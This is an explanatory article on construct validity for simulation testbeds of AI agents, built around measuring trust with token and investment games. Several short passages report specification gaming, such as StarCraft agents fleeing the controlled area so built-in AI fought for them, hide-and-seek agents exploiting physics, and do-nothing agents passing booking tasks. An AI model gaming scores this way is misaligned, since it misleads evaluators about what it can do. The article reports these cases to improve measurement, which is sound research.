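# Construct validity in simulation testbeds: how to check that a test measures the concept it names

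## What a testbed score is supposed to show

Construct validity is the degree to which a test score is evidence about the construct that the testers set out to measure. A construct is an abstract property that nobody can observe directly, such as trust, cooperation or coordination. Psychologists worked out the idea of construct validity in the 1950s for tests of personality and ability, and researchers now apply it to tests of artificial intelligence (AI), some of which take place in simulations. A simulation testbed is an artificial environment, including its agents, rules and scoring, that researchers use to measure something about an agent. An agent is a program that takes in information about its surroundings and chooses actions. Many recent agents run on a large language model, a system that has learned from large amounts of text to produce text. Researchers usually report testbed results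 under the name of a construct.

### From a concept to a claim

The difficulty appears even in a very small testbed, where two agents, A and B, play a game with tokens. A starts with ten tokens and may give any number to B. The environment doubles what A gives, and B decides how many to give back. The researchers average the number A gives over many rounds and publish the average as A's "trust" score, so a model that averages 8 ranks as more trusting than one that averages 3.

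A score of 8 may not measure the intended construct. A may have handed over eight tokens because it expected B to return some. But A may also tend to give, gamble or pick large numbers in general, or it may have misread the instructions and treated the transfer as a fee. Each of these other explanations is a confound, a rival cause that could produce the same behaviour as the construct, and the score is 8 in every case.

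*Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) describes a benchmark (a standard test for comparing AI systems) as a phenomenon, a task that stands in for it, a metric that scores the task, and a claim about the phenomenon. If we count the definition separately, the token game has five stages: concept, definition, task, score and claim. Each step from one stage to the next can go wrong. Defining trust as handing over tokens leaves out A's expectations about B, which are a large part of what people ordinarily mean by trust. Researchers with a better definition may still write instructions that never tell A that B can give tokens back. The score can hide differences that the task revealed, since an agent that hands over 5 tokens every time and an agent that alternates between 0 and 10 both average 5. The claim can also go further than the score supports. *Risk Analysis Techniques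 for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems* (2025) gives the example of an agent that is greedy in a stylised prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each of two players gains by betraying the other, although both would do better if they cooperated. The same agent may not be greedy in a complicated real negotiation over resources.

Zhu and Chang (2026), in *When Guardrails Look Effective*, documented this problem in their own testbed, a simulated market where a buyer agent and a seller agent bargained over hotel rooms. They wanted to know whether two platform rules would raise welfare, the total gain to both sides. One rule blocked questions about the buyer's budget and other private facts, and the other stopped the seller from forcing optional extras into the basic package. The first version showed welfare gains of 87.4, 35.0 and 28.8 units for small, medium and larger versions of the same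 language model. But the sellers under the rules also used a different offer format, and their buyers could choose individual extras, while other buyers had to accept or reject a whole bundle. Once Zhu and Chang gave every condition the same format and buying procedure, the three effects became +7.2, −13.9 and +23.8, and only the negative one was statistically distinguishable from zero. They do not conclude that the rules fail, only that the original experiment could not show whether they work, because it had varied the offer format along with the rules.

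The same testbed had a second construct that was easier to overlook, the "self-interested" seller. When Zhu and Chang told the seller more forcefully to pursue profit, its average profit fell from 57.5 to 33.8. Three buyer profiles with two runs each are far too little data to show that the seller was not self-interested, but the result does mean that the only basis for the label was a line in the prompt.

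### Two ways for a score to mislead

The term construct validity came from an American Psychological Association committee that spent 1950 to 1954 deciding what testers should investigate before publishing a test. *Construct Validity in Psychological Tests* (Cronbach and Meehl, 1955) gave the idea its standard statement. It addresses cases where no outside measure is good enough to check a test against, as when a clinician wants to measure a hidden trait. An employer who uses a block-sorting test to predict job performance, by contrast, can compare scores with performance.

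Cronbach and Meehl's worked example is a test, X, that correlates 0.50 with how much students' palms sweat when they hear that they have failed a psychology exam. (A correlation runs from −1 to 1, with 0 meaning no linear relation.) We can use X to forecast sweating without deciding what X measures. But if somebody claims that X measures proneness to anxiety, they have to consider other explanations. X might measure academic ambition, with ambitious students sweating when they fail. Cronbach and Meehl then imagine further findings, in which X correlates 0.68 with an established anxiety scale and 0.45 with fraternity brothers' ratings of tenseness, but hardly at all with vocational aims or social class. We would not expect this pattern if X measured ambition, so that explanation becomes hard to maintain. Similarly, an average of 8 in the token game needs little defence as a forecast of how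 many tokens A will hand over tomorrow, but treating it as a measure of trust requires the kind of case that Cronbach and Meehl built for X.

Messick argued in *Validity of Psychological Assessment* (1995) that validity is a property of what scores mean, not of the test itself, so the same score can support one interpretation and not another. *Measurement to Meaning* (Salaudeen, Reuel and colleagues, 2025) illustrates this with a system that solves problems from the International Mathematical Olympiad. That result is reasonable evidence that the system can also answer textbook questions in linear algebra, but much weaker evidence of human-level reasoning, which also includes common sense and adaptability. A claim needs more evidence the further it is from what the researchers measured.

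Messick also named two ways in which a test fails its construct. Underrepresentation occurs when the test leaves out part of the construct. If trust includes withdrawing trust from a partner who has abused it, the token game underrepresents trust, because a single round gives A no occasion to withdraw it. The opposite fault, irrelevant variance, occurs when scores differ because of something other than the construct. It can lower scores, as when a model writes "eight" where the scoring program accepts only digits, receives a zero, and so looks distrustful. It can also raise them, as when a model has seen the game in its training text and repeats the textbook answer. Messick thought that every test has both faults to some degree.

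*Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents* (Çağatan and Zhao, 2026) reports a clear case of a score that was too high. The study tested language models in small grid worlds that other researchers had designed to study safety. In one, a tile marked "I" can interrupt the agent, and a hidden score records whether the agent accepts interruption or avoids it. One model scored 41, about as high as the task allows, but its written reasoning showed that it mistook the tile for an object to collect. It walked onto the tile and, when the environment shut it down, concluded that the object "must have been picked up". Anyone with only the score would have credited the model with a disposition to accept being switched off. *Measurement Without Validity* (Caban, 2026) cites a cruder case, an audit in which agents that did nothing passed 38% of the airline-booking tasks in a benchmark.

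### Repeating a measurement is not validating it

Reliability is the degree to which repeating a measurement gives the same result. *When Evaluators of AI Agents Disagree* (2026) distinguishes this agreement under the same conditions from construct validity, which is agreement with what the measure is meant to capture.

Suppose, in a hypothetical token game, that researchers run four batches of a hundred rounds each, and A hands over an average of 6.0, 6.1, 5.9 and 6.0 tokens. The measurement is highly reliable. The researchers then replace B with a box that cannot return anything, tell A so, and repeat the four batches. A now hands over 5.8 tokens on average, so only about 0.2 of the original 6 depended on the prospect of getting something back. The other 5.8 are just as repeatable, but they do not reflect trust in B under any definition that involves expecting a return. Running more rounds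 with B would have made the estimate of 6.0 more precise without showing why A hands over the tokens.

Agreement among judges has the same limit. Caban points out that when a faulty simulation distorts the transcripts, raters can agree perfectly about them and still have reliably measured only the distortion.

Poor reliability is a separate problem, because a score that changes from run to run is weak evidence about anything. Zhu and Chang took the four buyer profiles with the largest welfare gains, which averaged 229 units, and ran each condition three more times. The average fell to 37.6, with an interval that included zero. Some decline was expected because they had picked the four for being extreme. Stronger evidence of poor reliability is that differences between repeated runs accounted for half of all the variation in this small sample, even though they had set the model to a low level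 of randomness.

### Kinds of evidence

Since no single comparison settles what a score means, testers collect evidence of several kinds. Applied to the token game, the usual ones come down to these questions:

- Face validity: does the game look, at first sight, like a test of trust?
- Content validity: do the tasks cover all the important parts of trust?
- Convergent validity: does the score rise and fall with other measures of trust?
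- Discriminant validity: does the score stay apart from measures of other things, such as generosity or appetite for risk?
- Predictive validity: does the score forecast what the agent will do later, outside the test?

Cronbach and Meehl treated construct validation as one type of study alongside predictive and content studies. Messick combined them all into a single judgement about what the score means, and specialists still disagree about how far to combine them. The token game has high face validity, as did the hotel market, but on either view that is the weakest evidence that a test measures the concept it names.

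### What is different about simulations with several agents

Most tests of language models are sets of questions with an answer key, whereas a simulation has an agent act in an environment over a series of steps. At each step the agent receives an observation, which is the part of the simulated world it can see, and chooses an action. The environment may then return a reward, a number that represents how well the agent is doing. The agent chooses actions according to its policy, which gives the probability of each action based on everything the agent has observed and done so far. Reinforcement learning, a common way of training agents, adjusts the policy by trial and error so that the agent collects more reward.

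The designer of a multi-agent test has to decide which agents play together. The agent being measured is called the focal agent, and the others are its partners. In self-play the partners are copies of the focal agent, while in cross-play they are agents produced by a separate process. The two can give very different scores because copies share whatever idiosyncratic habits their training produced.

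Partners are therefore part of the measuring instrument. Leibo, Duéñez-Guzmán and colleagues (2021) built a test suite on this fact in *Scalable Evaluation of Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Melting Pot*. They argue that one agent's behaviour is part of another agent's environment, so a policy that works well with one set of partners can become useless when the partners change. Each of their tests combines a physical world with a population of partners that the focal agents never met in training, and swapping the population creates a new test in the same world. A question set has no equivalent of these partners, because its questions do not react to the answers.

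*Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (Zhou, Sun and colleagues, 2026) measured how much an agent's score depends on its conversation partner by replacing simulated partners with people. It used τ-bench, a benchmark in which an agent handles airline and retail requests from a customer played by a language model. The same agent worked through the same 165 tasks with 451 human participants and with 31 different simulated customers. The agent succeeded 63.6% of the time with people and did better with most of the general-purpose simulators, with a success rate as high as 77.8%. The simulated customers were politer, gave complete information at the start and rarely pushed back after a mistake. Because the agent was the same, the gap of up to 14 points came from the change of customer. The human participants were playing scripted roles, so they are an imperfect standard,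 though a better one than a second language model. Caban reports that in *Lost in Simulation* (2026), which also kept the agent fixed, success rates moved by as much as 9 points depending on which model played the customer. Simulated customers can also break the rules of their role, which *UserProxyBench* (2026) found in nearly a quarter of the runs that counted as successes.

A second complication is that behaviour in a simulation, unlike a single answer to a question, is a long sequence that the score reduces to one number. Suppose the token game lasts five rounds. One agent hands over 2, 4, 6, 8 and 10 tokens, raising the amount each time B has returned something. Another hands over 6 every time, whatever B does. Both total 30. Zhu and Chang give the general form of the problem. Let τ be the full record of an episode, φ(τ) the part that the scorer keeps, and z(τ) the property of interest,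 here whether A responded to B's conduct. If two episodes have φ(τ₁) = φ(τ₂) but z(τ₁) ≠ z(τ₂), then no calculation on φ can recover z. Computing more statistics from the same totals therefore does not help, and the researchers have to keep more of the record.

Agents also find ways to score well that the designers did not anticipate. *AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026) collects 26 accounts of surprising behaviour by AI systems, several of them from multi-agent simulators. In early experiments with a testbed based on the video game StarCraft II, teams of agents were meant to learn to fight together. Rewards rose and training seemed to be going to plan, but when the researchers watched the games, they saw that the agents had learned to run out of the area in which the testbed controlled them. The game's built-in AI then took over the units and fought the battle competently.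 A "coordination" score from those runs would have measured the built-in AI's play instead of the agents'. The hide-and-seek agents of *Emergent Tool Use From Multi-Agent Autocurricula* (2019) are a more mixed case. The seekers learned to climb onto a box and "surf" it to the hiders' shelter, which the physics engine allowed because agents could push themselves along without touching the ground. They were using an object to reach a goal, so "tool use" is not a false description, but part of their success came from a quirk of the simulator.

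Whether the agent understood that it was breaking the spirit of the task makes no difference to measurement. NIST, the US standards agency, took this position in November 2025, saying that an unintended solution matters because the evaluation may not be measuring what its designers think it measures. NIST considers agent tests especially vulnerable because agents often have tools, such as the ability to run code, that give them many ways to reach a solution.

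Making the simulation more lifelike is a natural response, but it makes the results harder to explain. Social scientists have faced this trade-off for decades with simpler simulations. *Do Large Language Models Solve the Problems of Agent-Based Modeling?* (Larooij and Törnberg, 2025) reviews simulations of social life in which language models play the people. Larooij and Törnberg argue that language models make the trade-off worse. The agents talk and behave more like people, but nobody can say why a particular model produced a particular output, and the same input can lead to different outputs. Messick had made a related point about "authentic" simulations of real tasks in education, where test-takers may be responding to contextual clues that have nothing to do with the construct. The bare token game probably leaves out much of trust. A simulated town with gossip, debts and friendships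 would include more of it, but each transfer of tokens would also have many more possible explanations.

### How often researchers check

Bean and colleagues carried out the fullest survey of current practice. They started with 46,114 articles from leading conferences on machine learning and language processing. After keyword searches and screening, 29 expert reviewers examined 445 papers that introduced a benchmark for language models. Of these papers, 78.2% defined what they were measuring, but the reviewers judged 47.8% of those definitions to be contested, so only about four papers in ten offered a definition that most specialists would accept. Evidence that the benchmark was valid appeared in 53.4% of the papers, though merely suggesting that the design captured users' intentions better than earlier ones counted as evidence. Only 35.2% compared their results with another benchmark for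 a similar phenomenon, which can provide convergent evidence, and only 16.0% used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests when comparing models.

These percentages are somewhat noisy. In a sample of 46 papers that two reviewers both coded, their agreement was moderate (0.52, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect). The review also leaves out benchmarks that companies release without going through a conference. Most of the language-model benchmarks it covers are not simulations, so it does not show how often simulation testbeds fail.

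There is less evidence from work closer to simulations, but it supports the same conclusion. The audit that Caban cites found flawed tasks in seven of ten popular agent benchmarks. Larooij and Törnberg found that many studies of simulated societies relied entirely on whether observers found the agents' behaviour believable for validation, which tests only face validity.

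## Defining the concept before testing it: the case of trust

Researchers who want to measure trust have to decide what they mean by the word before they build anything. *The Meanings of Trust* reports that scholars still disagree about this, and that the confusion makes it hard to compare one study of trust with another. If two teams publish different "trust" scores for the same language model, they may simply have measured different things. The work of definition has five steps:

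1. Collect the meanings that people in the field actually use.
2. Choose one, and connect it to behaviour that somebody could observe.
3. Write down what the definition excludes.
4. List the other causes that could produce the same behaviour.
5. State, before running the test, which pattern of results would count against the claim.

### Background and systematised concepts

Political scientists have terms for the first two steps. In *Measurement Validity*, Adcock and Collier (2001) use "background concept" for all the meanings people associate with a word, and "systematised concept" for the specific formulation a researcher adopts, usually with an explicit definition.

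Suppose a critic objects to a study that scores Mexico 5 out of 10 for democracy before 2000, when the long-dominant party lost the presidency. The critic may think the score is wrong by the study's own definition, which is a dispute about measurement, or that the definition leaves out something essential to democracy. Researchers can use better data on Mexico to check whether the score fits the definition, but not whether the definition is a good one. Adcock and Collier therefore judge a measure only against the study's definition, which they call the systematised concept, and argue about the definition separately.

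Wallach, Desai and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, apply this framework to generative AI. They argue that machine-learning researchers often go straight from the background concept to the measuring instrument. Two widely used benchmarks for stereotyping, StereoSet and CrowS-Pairs, start from a broad definition of a stereotype and then depend on the judgement of crowdworkers. The definitions leave unclear whether a factually true generalisation about a group is a stereotype, so workers could disagree, and nobody can tell exactly what the resulting scores measure.

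Wallach and colleagues consider a concept fully systematised only when researchers have named the observable variables and explained how to combine them. To measure how far a text demeans social groups, for example, researchers might count phrases that compare a group to an animal, count several other such patterns, and add up the totals. This stage involves no code, so people who are not engineers can take part. Someone with a disability might point out that the list omits the familiar pattern of calling disabled people "inspirational".

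The right definition depends on the purpose of the study. *The Benchmark Trap* (Branford and Kraft, 2026) gives the example of mathematical ability. A software engineer may want to measure it to see how accurate a model will be in an application, while a cognitive scientist may want to compare the model with people. Adcock and Collier warn researchers against claiming that the background concept rules out every definition except their own, and consider it more productive to explain why a definition suits the study. They also think a one-sentence definition is not enough, because readers need to know the parts of the concept and how it differs from related concepts.

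### Four accounts of trust

Much research on trust in organisations starts from *An Integrative Model of Organizational Trust* (Mayer, Davis and Schoorman, 1995), which defines trust as a willingness to be vulnerable to another party. The trustor expects the other party, the trustee, to do something that matters to the trustor, and is willing to depend on this whether or not it can monitor or control the trustee. The paper distinguishes this willingness from acting on it. Handing over an important job is "risk taking in relationship", which happens when the trustor's trust exceeds the risk it perceives in the situation. Since a testbed records acts, its score is indirect evidence of trust under this definition.

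The sociologist Diego Gambetta gave a simpler account in 1988. On his account, we trust someone when we think they are likely enough to help us, or at least not harm us, that we would consider cooperating with them, whatever their motives. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Trust* classes this as a risk-assessment view and notes the usual criticism, that it does not distinguish trusting people from merely relying on them.

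For the political scientist Russell Hardin, whether I trust you depends on why I expect you to be reliable. In a 2002 passage reproduced by InterPARES Trust, a research project on digital records, he says that I trust you because you want our relationship to continue and so have your own interest in taking my interests into account. He calls this encapsulated interest. The account excludes coercion. According to *Trust, Distrust, and Power*, Hardin denies that trust applies when one person is holding a gun to the other's head, however predictable the victim's behaviour may be. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy objects that the account is still too broad. A sexist employer might treat the women who work for him well only because he wants to keep them around to daydream about. This makes him reliable, but the women would hardly call him trustworthy if they knew his reason.

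In *Trust and Antitrust* (1986), the philosopher Annette Baier distinguishes trust from other reliance by whether we rely on someone's good will towards us. Kant's neighbours used his regular habits as a clock. If he had slept in one day, they might have been disappointed, but he would not have betrayed them, because they were relying on his habits and not on his good will. Critics reply that we often trust strangers without assuming that they wish us well. Katherine Hawley's alternative, described in the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics and Epistemology of Trust*, replaces good will with a commitment. If you always bring too much lunch to work, a colleague may rely on the leftovers, but this is not trust, because you never committed to providing them.

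### A delegated task with a paid monitor

These accounts can imply different conclusions about a single episode. Suppose agent A needs somebody to clean up a set of records and will lose 10 tokens if the job goes wrong. A delegates the job to agent B, but also pays 2 tokens for a monitor that will reveal any mistake in time for A to correct it.

| Definition of trust | Does A trust B? | What the researchers still need to find out |
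|---|---|---|
| Willingness to be vulnerable (Mayer and colleagues) | Less than if A had delegated without the monitor | Whether A would have delegated with no monitor available |
| Expectation of B's conduct (Gambetta) | Yes, if A thought B likely enough to do the job | How likely A thought it was, with and without the monitor |
| Encapsulated interest (Hardin) | Only if A thinks B wants to go on working with A | Why A expected B to do the job |
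| Reliance on good will (Baier) | Not so far as A is relying on B's fear of being caught | How much A was willing to leave to B's good will |

Mayer and colleagues tell researchers to score monitoring in reverse, so that more monitoring counts as less risk-taking. In a later lecture, *Trust*, Baier adds that trusting people includes giving them discretionary powers. A monitor that lets A overrule B at every step leaves B with few such powers.

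The choice of definition can reverse a ranking. Suppose one model delegates all ten of its jobs and pays for the monitor every time, while another delegates five jobs without a monitor and does the other five itself. The first model wins 10 to 5 if the score counts every delegated job, but loses 0 to 5 if it counts only those delegated without a monitor.

Measuring trust under even a single definition takes more than one decision from A. Let p be A's estimate of the probability that B does the job properly when nobody is watching. If A cares only about its expected number of tokens, and the monitor always prevents the loss, A should pay 2 tokens whenever (1 − p) × 10 is greater than 2, that is, when p is below 0.8. An agent with p = 0.7 would therefore pay a fee of 2 tokens but refuse a fee of 4, although its opinion of B hasn't changed. To measure A's expectation, researchers have to vary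 the fee and see where A stops paying.

Of the four definitions, willingness to be vulnerable is probably the easiest to build into a testbed, because designers can control the stakes and the safeguards directly. Hardin's and Baier's accounts depend on A's reasons for expecting good conduct, which are much harder to observe. A working definition might be that A trusts B with a job to the extent that A chooses to rely on B for something A needs, without safeguards, because A expects B to do the job.

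*AI-Assisted Systematization for Evaluating GenAI Systems* (2026) proposes a standard format for defining concepts, in which a concept consists of patterns with slots to fill. Here the pattern would be "trustor leaves resource with trustee under safeguard", and the safeguard slot could take the values "none", "paid monitor" and "right to cancel". The researchers also have to decide which episodes to describe. *A Shared Standard for Valid Measurement of Generative AI Systems' Capabilities* (2024) recommends putting every measurement task in the form "measure the [amount] of a [concept] in [instances] from a [population]". A team might measure the share of jobs that A delegates without a safeguard, in first meetings with unfamiliar partners, drawn from all the office tasks that the simulation can generate. This wording makes it clear that the score will not cover how A treats a partner who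 has let it down.

### What the definition excludes

Trustworthiness is a quality of the trustee. When A delegates work to B, the delegation is evidence about A's trust, but evidence about B's trustworthiness comes from the work B does. An agent can trust a partner that does not deserve it. Mayer and colleagues divide trustworthiness into ability, benevolence and integrity, and a partner can have one of these and lack another, as when it is well-meaning but incompetent.

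Cooperation can happen without trust. Mayer and colleagues describe an employee who distrusts a colleague but works with him because a powerful manager would punish the colleague for any harm to the employee. The employee seems trusting to an observer, but he takes hardly any risk. Many testbeds have rules that reduce risk in a similar way, such as an automatic refund when a partner fails to deliver.

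Trust also requires more than predictability. A boss who always punishes employees for bringing bad news is predictable, and for that reason they keep bad news to themselves. People can take risks without trusting anyone. A farmer who plants crops is gambling on rain, but is not vulnerable to another party.

Finally, trust is usually trust in a particular party to do a particular thing. A may trust B to clean records but not to negotiate a contract. An average over all partners and jobs is a better measure of what Mayer and colleagues call the propensity to trust, a trustor's general willingness to trust before it knows anything about a particular trustee.

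### Rival causes and results that would count against the claim

Adcock and Collier treat every interpretation of a score as a falsifiable claim that needs evidence. In the delegation example, the claim is that A leaves jobs unmonitored because it expects B to do them. The confounds from the token game apply here too, since A might like gambles, want B to have the work or have misunderstood the task. A might also delegate everything by habit or be unable to do the job itself.

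Researchers can write down beforehand what result they would expect under each rival explanation. If habit explains the behaviour, A will delegate as often to a partner that has failed nine jobs out of ten as to one that has completed nine out of ten. If A delegates only because it has no alternative, it will stop once it can do the job itself at the same cost. The researchers should also say how large a difference they expect, since almost any two sets of runs will differ a little. Economists have worked out ways to use the investment game, which the token game resembles, to separate several of these causes in people.

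Sometimes the results show that the definition needs work. Adcock and Collier give the example of elected governments in Central and South America that had little power over matters the military kept for itself. Definitions based only on procedures such as free elections could score these countries as highly democratic, so scholars added the condition that an elected government must have real power to govern. Adcock and Collier call this a friendly amendment because it keeps the original idea and expresses it better. Testbed designers can make such amendments too, but they should then test the new definition on new runs, because otherwise they can make any claim hold by redefining trust as whatever the agent did.

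### Whether a definition made for people fits a language model

All four accounts were written about people, but there is a reasonable case for applying some of them to language models. A model can give up control of a resource, treat partners differently according to their records, and state how likely it thinks a partner is to deliver, which is nearly all that Gambetta's account requires. Mayer and colleagues require the trustor to see the trustee as acting with volition. A model that treats its partner as an agent making choices could meet this condition even if the partner were a simple program.

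The argument against applying these definitions to language models is that they also refer to things a model may not have. Trust in Mayer and colleagues' sense requires something important to lose, and it is unclear whether losing tokens in a game matters to a language model. Baier's distinction depends on the possibility of betrayal, and there is no accepted way to tell whether a language model can be betrayed. The methods may not carry over either. Mayer and colleagues recommend a survey to measure willingness itself, but a model that fills in a trust questionnaire may only be reproducing the answers people give in its training text. Wallach and colleagues warn against simply transferring tests designed for humans to AI systems, and say that adapting them takes the same careful argument about concepts as writing new ones.

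Researchers can claim that a model leaves more jobs unmonitored when its partner has a good record without taking a view on the model's inner life. But no delegation score can establish that the model trusts its partner in Baier's sense. Researchers who want to make only the behavioural claim can say so in the definition, and they would mislead fewer readers if they called the score "conditional delegation" instead of "trust".

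### Measuring single properties

Another way to make the problem more manageable is to measure something smaller, as Cecilia Tilli proposes in the Cooperative AI Foundation's *Agent Properties for Safe Interactions*. She argues that testing current language models on another prisoner's dilemma is unlikely to show how advanced agents will behave in real settings. More complicated games bring back the trade-off between realism and explanation, because cooperativeness is hard to distinguish from general reasoning ability in them. She also worries about framing, strategic incompetence and models that recognise a test.

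Tilli would break cooperative behaviour down into capabilities, which are what an agent can do, and propensities, which are what it tends to do. An agent may be able to deceive but rarely do so. For trust, telling reliable partners from unreliable ones is a capability, and leaving jobs unmonitored with partners that seem reliable is a propensity. An agent with only the capability would recognise a good partner and still check all of that partner's work. An agent without the capability might leave jobs unmonitored with every partner because they all seemed reliable to it.

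The proposal involves two kinds of research. In the first, researchers study how a property affects the outcome when agents interact. Tilli's example is a 2024 simulation by Piatti and colleagues, in which agents achieved more sustainable outcomes when they considered what would happen if everybody acted as they did. In the second, researchers assess to what extent a given agent has the property. They can use many different tasks for this, so the quirks of any single game matter less.

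Tilli's list, which came out of a 2025 workshop, has 27 properties in five groups. Trust is not among them, but trustworthiness is, as are several ingredients of trust, including the ability to assess others' trustworthiness and the assumptions an agent makes about partners it does not know. The properties overlap, and Tilli expects that many will need finer definitions. Complying with norms, for example, may mean obeying them to avoid the consequences of breaking them, or obeying them regardless. This is much like the difference between a partner who works well only when monitored and one who always does. The five steps therefore apply to each of these smaller properties too, although their definitions should be less contentious.

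The Cooperative AI Foundation proposal acknowledges a more serious difficulty, which is that nobody knows how much the approach depends on specifying the properties correctly. If an important property is missing or badly defined, earlier analysis may become obsolete. Tilli therefore reserves whole scenarios for testing hypotheses. If separate tests show that A is good at recognising reliable partners and starts out by assuming that strangers are unreliable, we would predict that A pays to monitor B's first few jobs and stops once B has done them well. If A instead keeps paying to the end, something is wrong with the account of A. Perhaps A recognises reliable partners when asked but does not use that knowledge when it has tokens at stake, or perhaps the list of properties omitted a strong aversion to losses.

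## Isolating trust with control conditions: the investment game

Since the 1990s, economists have separated trust from other causes of the same behavior, mostly with the investment game, which many of them call the trust game. Berg, Dickhaut and McCabe introduced it in *Trust, reciprocity, and social history* (1995) for experiments with people, and researchers now give it to language models as well. The token game in the earlier sections is a simplified version of the investment game.

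### How the game works

Each player starts with ten $1 bills. The trustors sit in one room and the trustees in another, and nobody learns who their partner is. A trustor may send any whole number of dollars from 0 to 10, and the experimenter triples it. The trustee then returns as much or as little as they like, and the game ends. A trustor who sends $4 gives the trustee $12, and breaks even if the trustee returns a third of it.

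If both players cared only about their own money, the trustee would keep everything. The trustor would foresee this and send nothing, so each would leave with $10. But if the trustor sends all $10, the pair has $40 to share instead of $20, and both can end up better off.

People did not play selfishly. *How to identify trust and reciprocity* (Cox, 2004) reports that trustors in the 1995 experiment sent $5.16 on average and got back $4.66, a loss of 50 cents. In a second version, players first saw how the earlier group had behaved. These trustors sent $5.36 and got back $6.46, but the increase in the amount sent was not statistically significant, according to EconPort, a digital library for experimental economics.

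The design already excludes some explanations, because trustors could not build a reputation, sign a contract or threaten punishment. But the confounds of the token game remain. Generosity, a taste for gambling or a misreading of the instructions could each lead a trustor to send $5. Generosity is especially cheap here, because the trustee receives $3 for every $1 the trustor gives up. Other causes lower the amount sent. For example, a trustor who expects a good return may still hold back because being cheated would hurt more than losing the money.

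Trustors who send equal amounts can also hold different beliefs. A cautious trustor who expects half of the tripled money back and a bold one who expects barely a third may both send $5.

### Removing the chance of a return

Cox ran three versions of the game at the University of Arizona, with different students in each. In the first, 32 pairs played the ordinary game. In the second, 30 trustors made the same decision with the same tripling, but they knew that the other person could not send anything back. Economists call this a dictator game because only one player makes a decision. These trustors could not have been sending money in the hope of a return.

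Trustors sent an average of $5.97 in the ordinary game and $3.63 in the no-return version. In the no-return version, 19 of the 30 trustors sent something even though they had nothing to gain. The difference was clearest in the share of trustors who sent all ten dollars, which was 13 of 32 in the ordinary game and 4 of 30 in the no-return version.

Let S be the average amount sent when the trustee can return money, and N the average when the trustee cannot. The part that depends on the prospect of a return is then

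T = S − N = 5.97 − 3.63 = 2.34.

So about 39% of the money sent in the ordinary game depended on a possible return, and trustors would have sent the rest anyway. If the chance of a return made no difference, a gap this large would arise only about once in a hundred such experiments. The spread of Cox's data and the size of his groups imply a 95% interval for the gap of roughly $0.40 to $4.30, so T could be a small part of the money sent or most of it. Because each student played only one version, Cox can conclude that trustors as a group showed trust but can't tell which of them did.

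Subtracting the amount sent in the no-return version can reverse a ranking of models by trust. Suppose one language model sends $8 in the ordinary game and $7.50 in the no-return version, while another sends $5 and $1. The first model looks more trusting in the ordinary game alone, but the difference between the two versions is $0.50 for the first model and $4 for the second.

Cox's third version applied the same idea to trustees. The 32 people in it held the same amounts as the trustees in the ordinary game, but no partner had chosen to send them anything. They gave away $2.06 on average, compared with the $4.94 that trustees returned in the ordinary game, which suggests that some trustees were repaying a kindness. The trustee result has held up less well than the trustor result. Mayo, McCabe and Krueger (2020), in *Studying the Robustness of the Triadic Trust Design with Mechanical Turk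 Subjects*, and Drucker, Horn and colleagues (2026), in *How to Identify Trust and Reciprocity*, repeated the experiment with people recruited online. Both again found that trustors send less when nothing can come back, but neither could confirm the difference among trustees. Di Bartolomeo and Papa (2015), in *Trust and reciprocity*, found that trustees do repay kindness, after accounting for how unequal the two players were when the trustee decided.

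Brülhart and Usunier (2012), in *Does the Trust Game Measure Trust?*, tested for generosity differently, by comparing what trustors sent to poor and to rich trustees. Altruistic trustors should send more to the poor. These trustors did not, so Brülhart and Usunier concluded that trust was the main motive. But their test would miss generosity that ignores the recipient's wealth, so the result is compatible with Cox's finding that many people send money even when they can't get any back.

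### Replacing the trustee with a lottery

The no-return version removes the trustor's risk along with the return. Bohnet and Zeckhauser (2004), in *Trust, risk and betrayal*, kept the risk and changed its source. Their first player chose between a sure $10 and a gamble that paid $15 if it went well and $8 if it went badly. They ran the gamble in three ways:

- A trustee decided, and would earn $15 by treating the first player well or $22 by exploiting them.
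- A draw from an urn decided, and a passive second person received the same $15 or $22.
- A draw from an urn decided, and there was no second person.

Bohnet and Zeckhauser asked the first players to name the lowest probability of winning $15 at which they would accept the gamble. Players whose figure was no higher than the real probability got the gamble, and the rest got $10. The real probability was 0.29 in every version, because 9 of the 31 trustees chose to treat their partner well and the experimenters filled the urn to match. Players gained nothing by misstating their figure, since it could not change the odds. A player who cared only about average winnings would name (10 − 8)/(15 − 8), or about 0.29, in all three versions.

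The average answers were 0.37 with the urn alone, 0.32 with the urn and a passive second person, and 0.54 with a trustee. So the second person's earnings made little difference overall, but players wanted much better odds when another person could exploit them. Bohnet and Zeckhauser attribute the gap of 0.22 between the last two averages to a "betrayal cost", an extra loss people feel when somebody lets them down. In *Betrayal aversion*, Bohnet, Greig and colleagues found that players across six countries, including Brazil, China and Oman, generally demanded better odds with a human partner.

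This makes any trust score harder to interpret. Let p be the trustor's estimate of the probability that the trustee will behave well, and q the lowest probability the trustor would accept. The trustor takes the chance only if p is at least q. With the average thresholds above, a player would accept a 0.45 chance of a good outcome from the urn but not from the trustee. Someone who sends nothing may therefore still think quite well of their partner.

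It is less clear whether the gap comes from betrayal. Bohnet and Zeckhauser acknowledge that players may instead dislike losing control, having to judge a stranger's character, or profiting from someone else's kindness. As evidence for betrayal, they cite experiments in which employers paid to punish workers who had put in little effort for a high wage, which a dislike of losing control would not explain. Those experiments show that people resent betrayal, but not how much of the 0.22 gap is due to it.

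### Comparing trust with a taste for risk

If sending money were just a form of gambling, people who like risk should send more. Houser, Schunk and Winter (2010), in *Distinguishing trust from risk*, tested this with 204 trustors at the University of Mannheim. They measured each trustor's taste for risk with ten choices between a safer and a riskier lottery. Each trustor also played one of four versions of the investment game. Two had a human trustee. In the other two a computer set the return, following the pattern of returns from the 1995 experiment, and in one of these a passive person received whatever the computer kept. The average amounts sent, out of 10 units, were:

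| Version | Risk-averse trustors | Risk-neutral trustors | Risk-seeking trustors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human trustee, no information about past returns | 3.6 | 5.1 | 4.7 |
| Human trustee, past returns shown | 5.6 | 5.1 | 6.1 |
| Computer, no second person | 4.7 | 5.0 | 5.9 |
| Computer, passive second person | 4.4 | 5.0 | 6.5 |

Trustors with a greater taste for risk sent more to a computer, but the amounts sent to a human trustee did not vary consistently with risk attitude. Overall, trustors more often sent nothing or everything to a human, and about half to a computer. Houser and colleagues conclude that risk attitudes are not closely related to trusting decisions.

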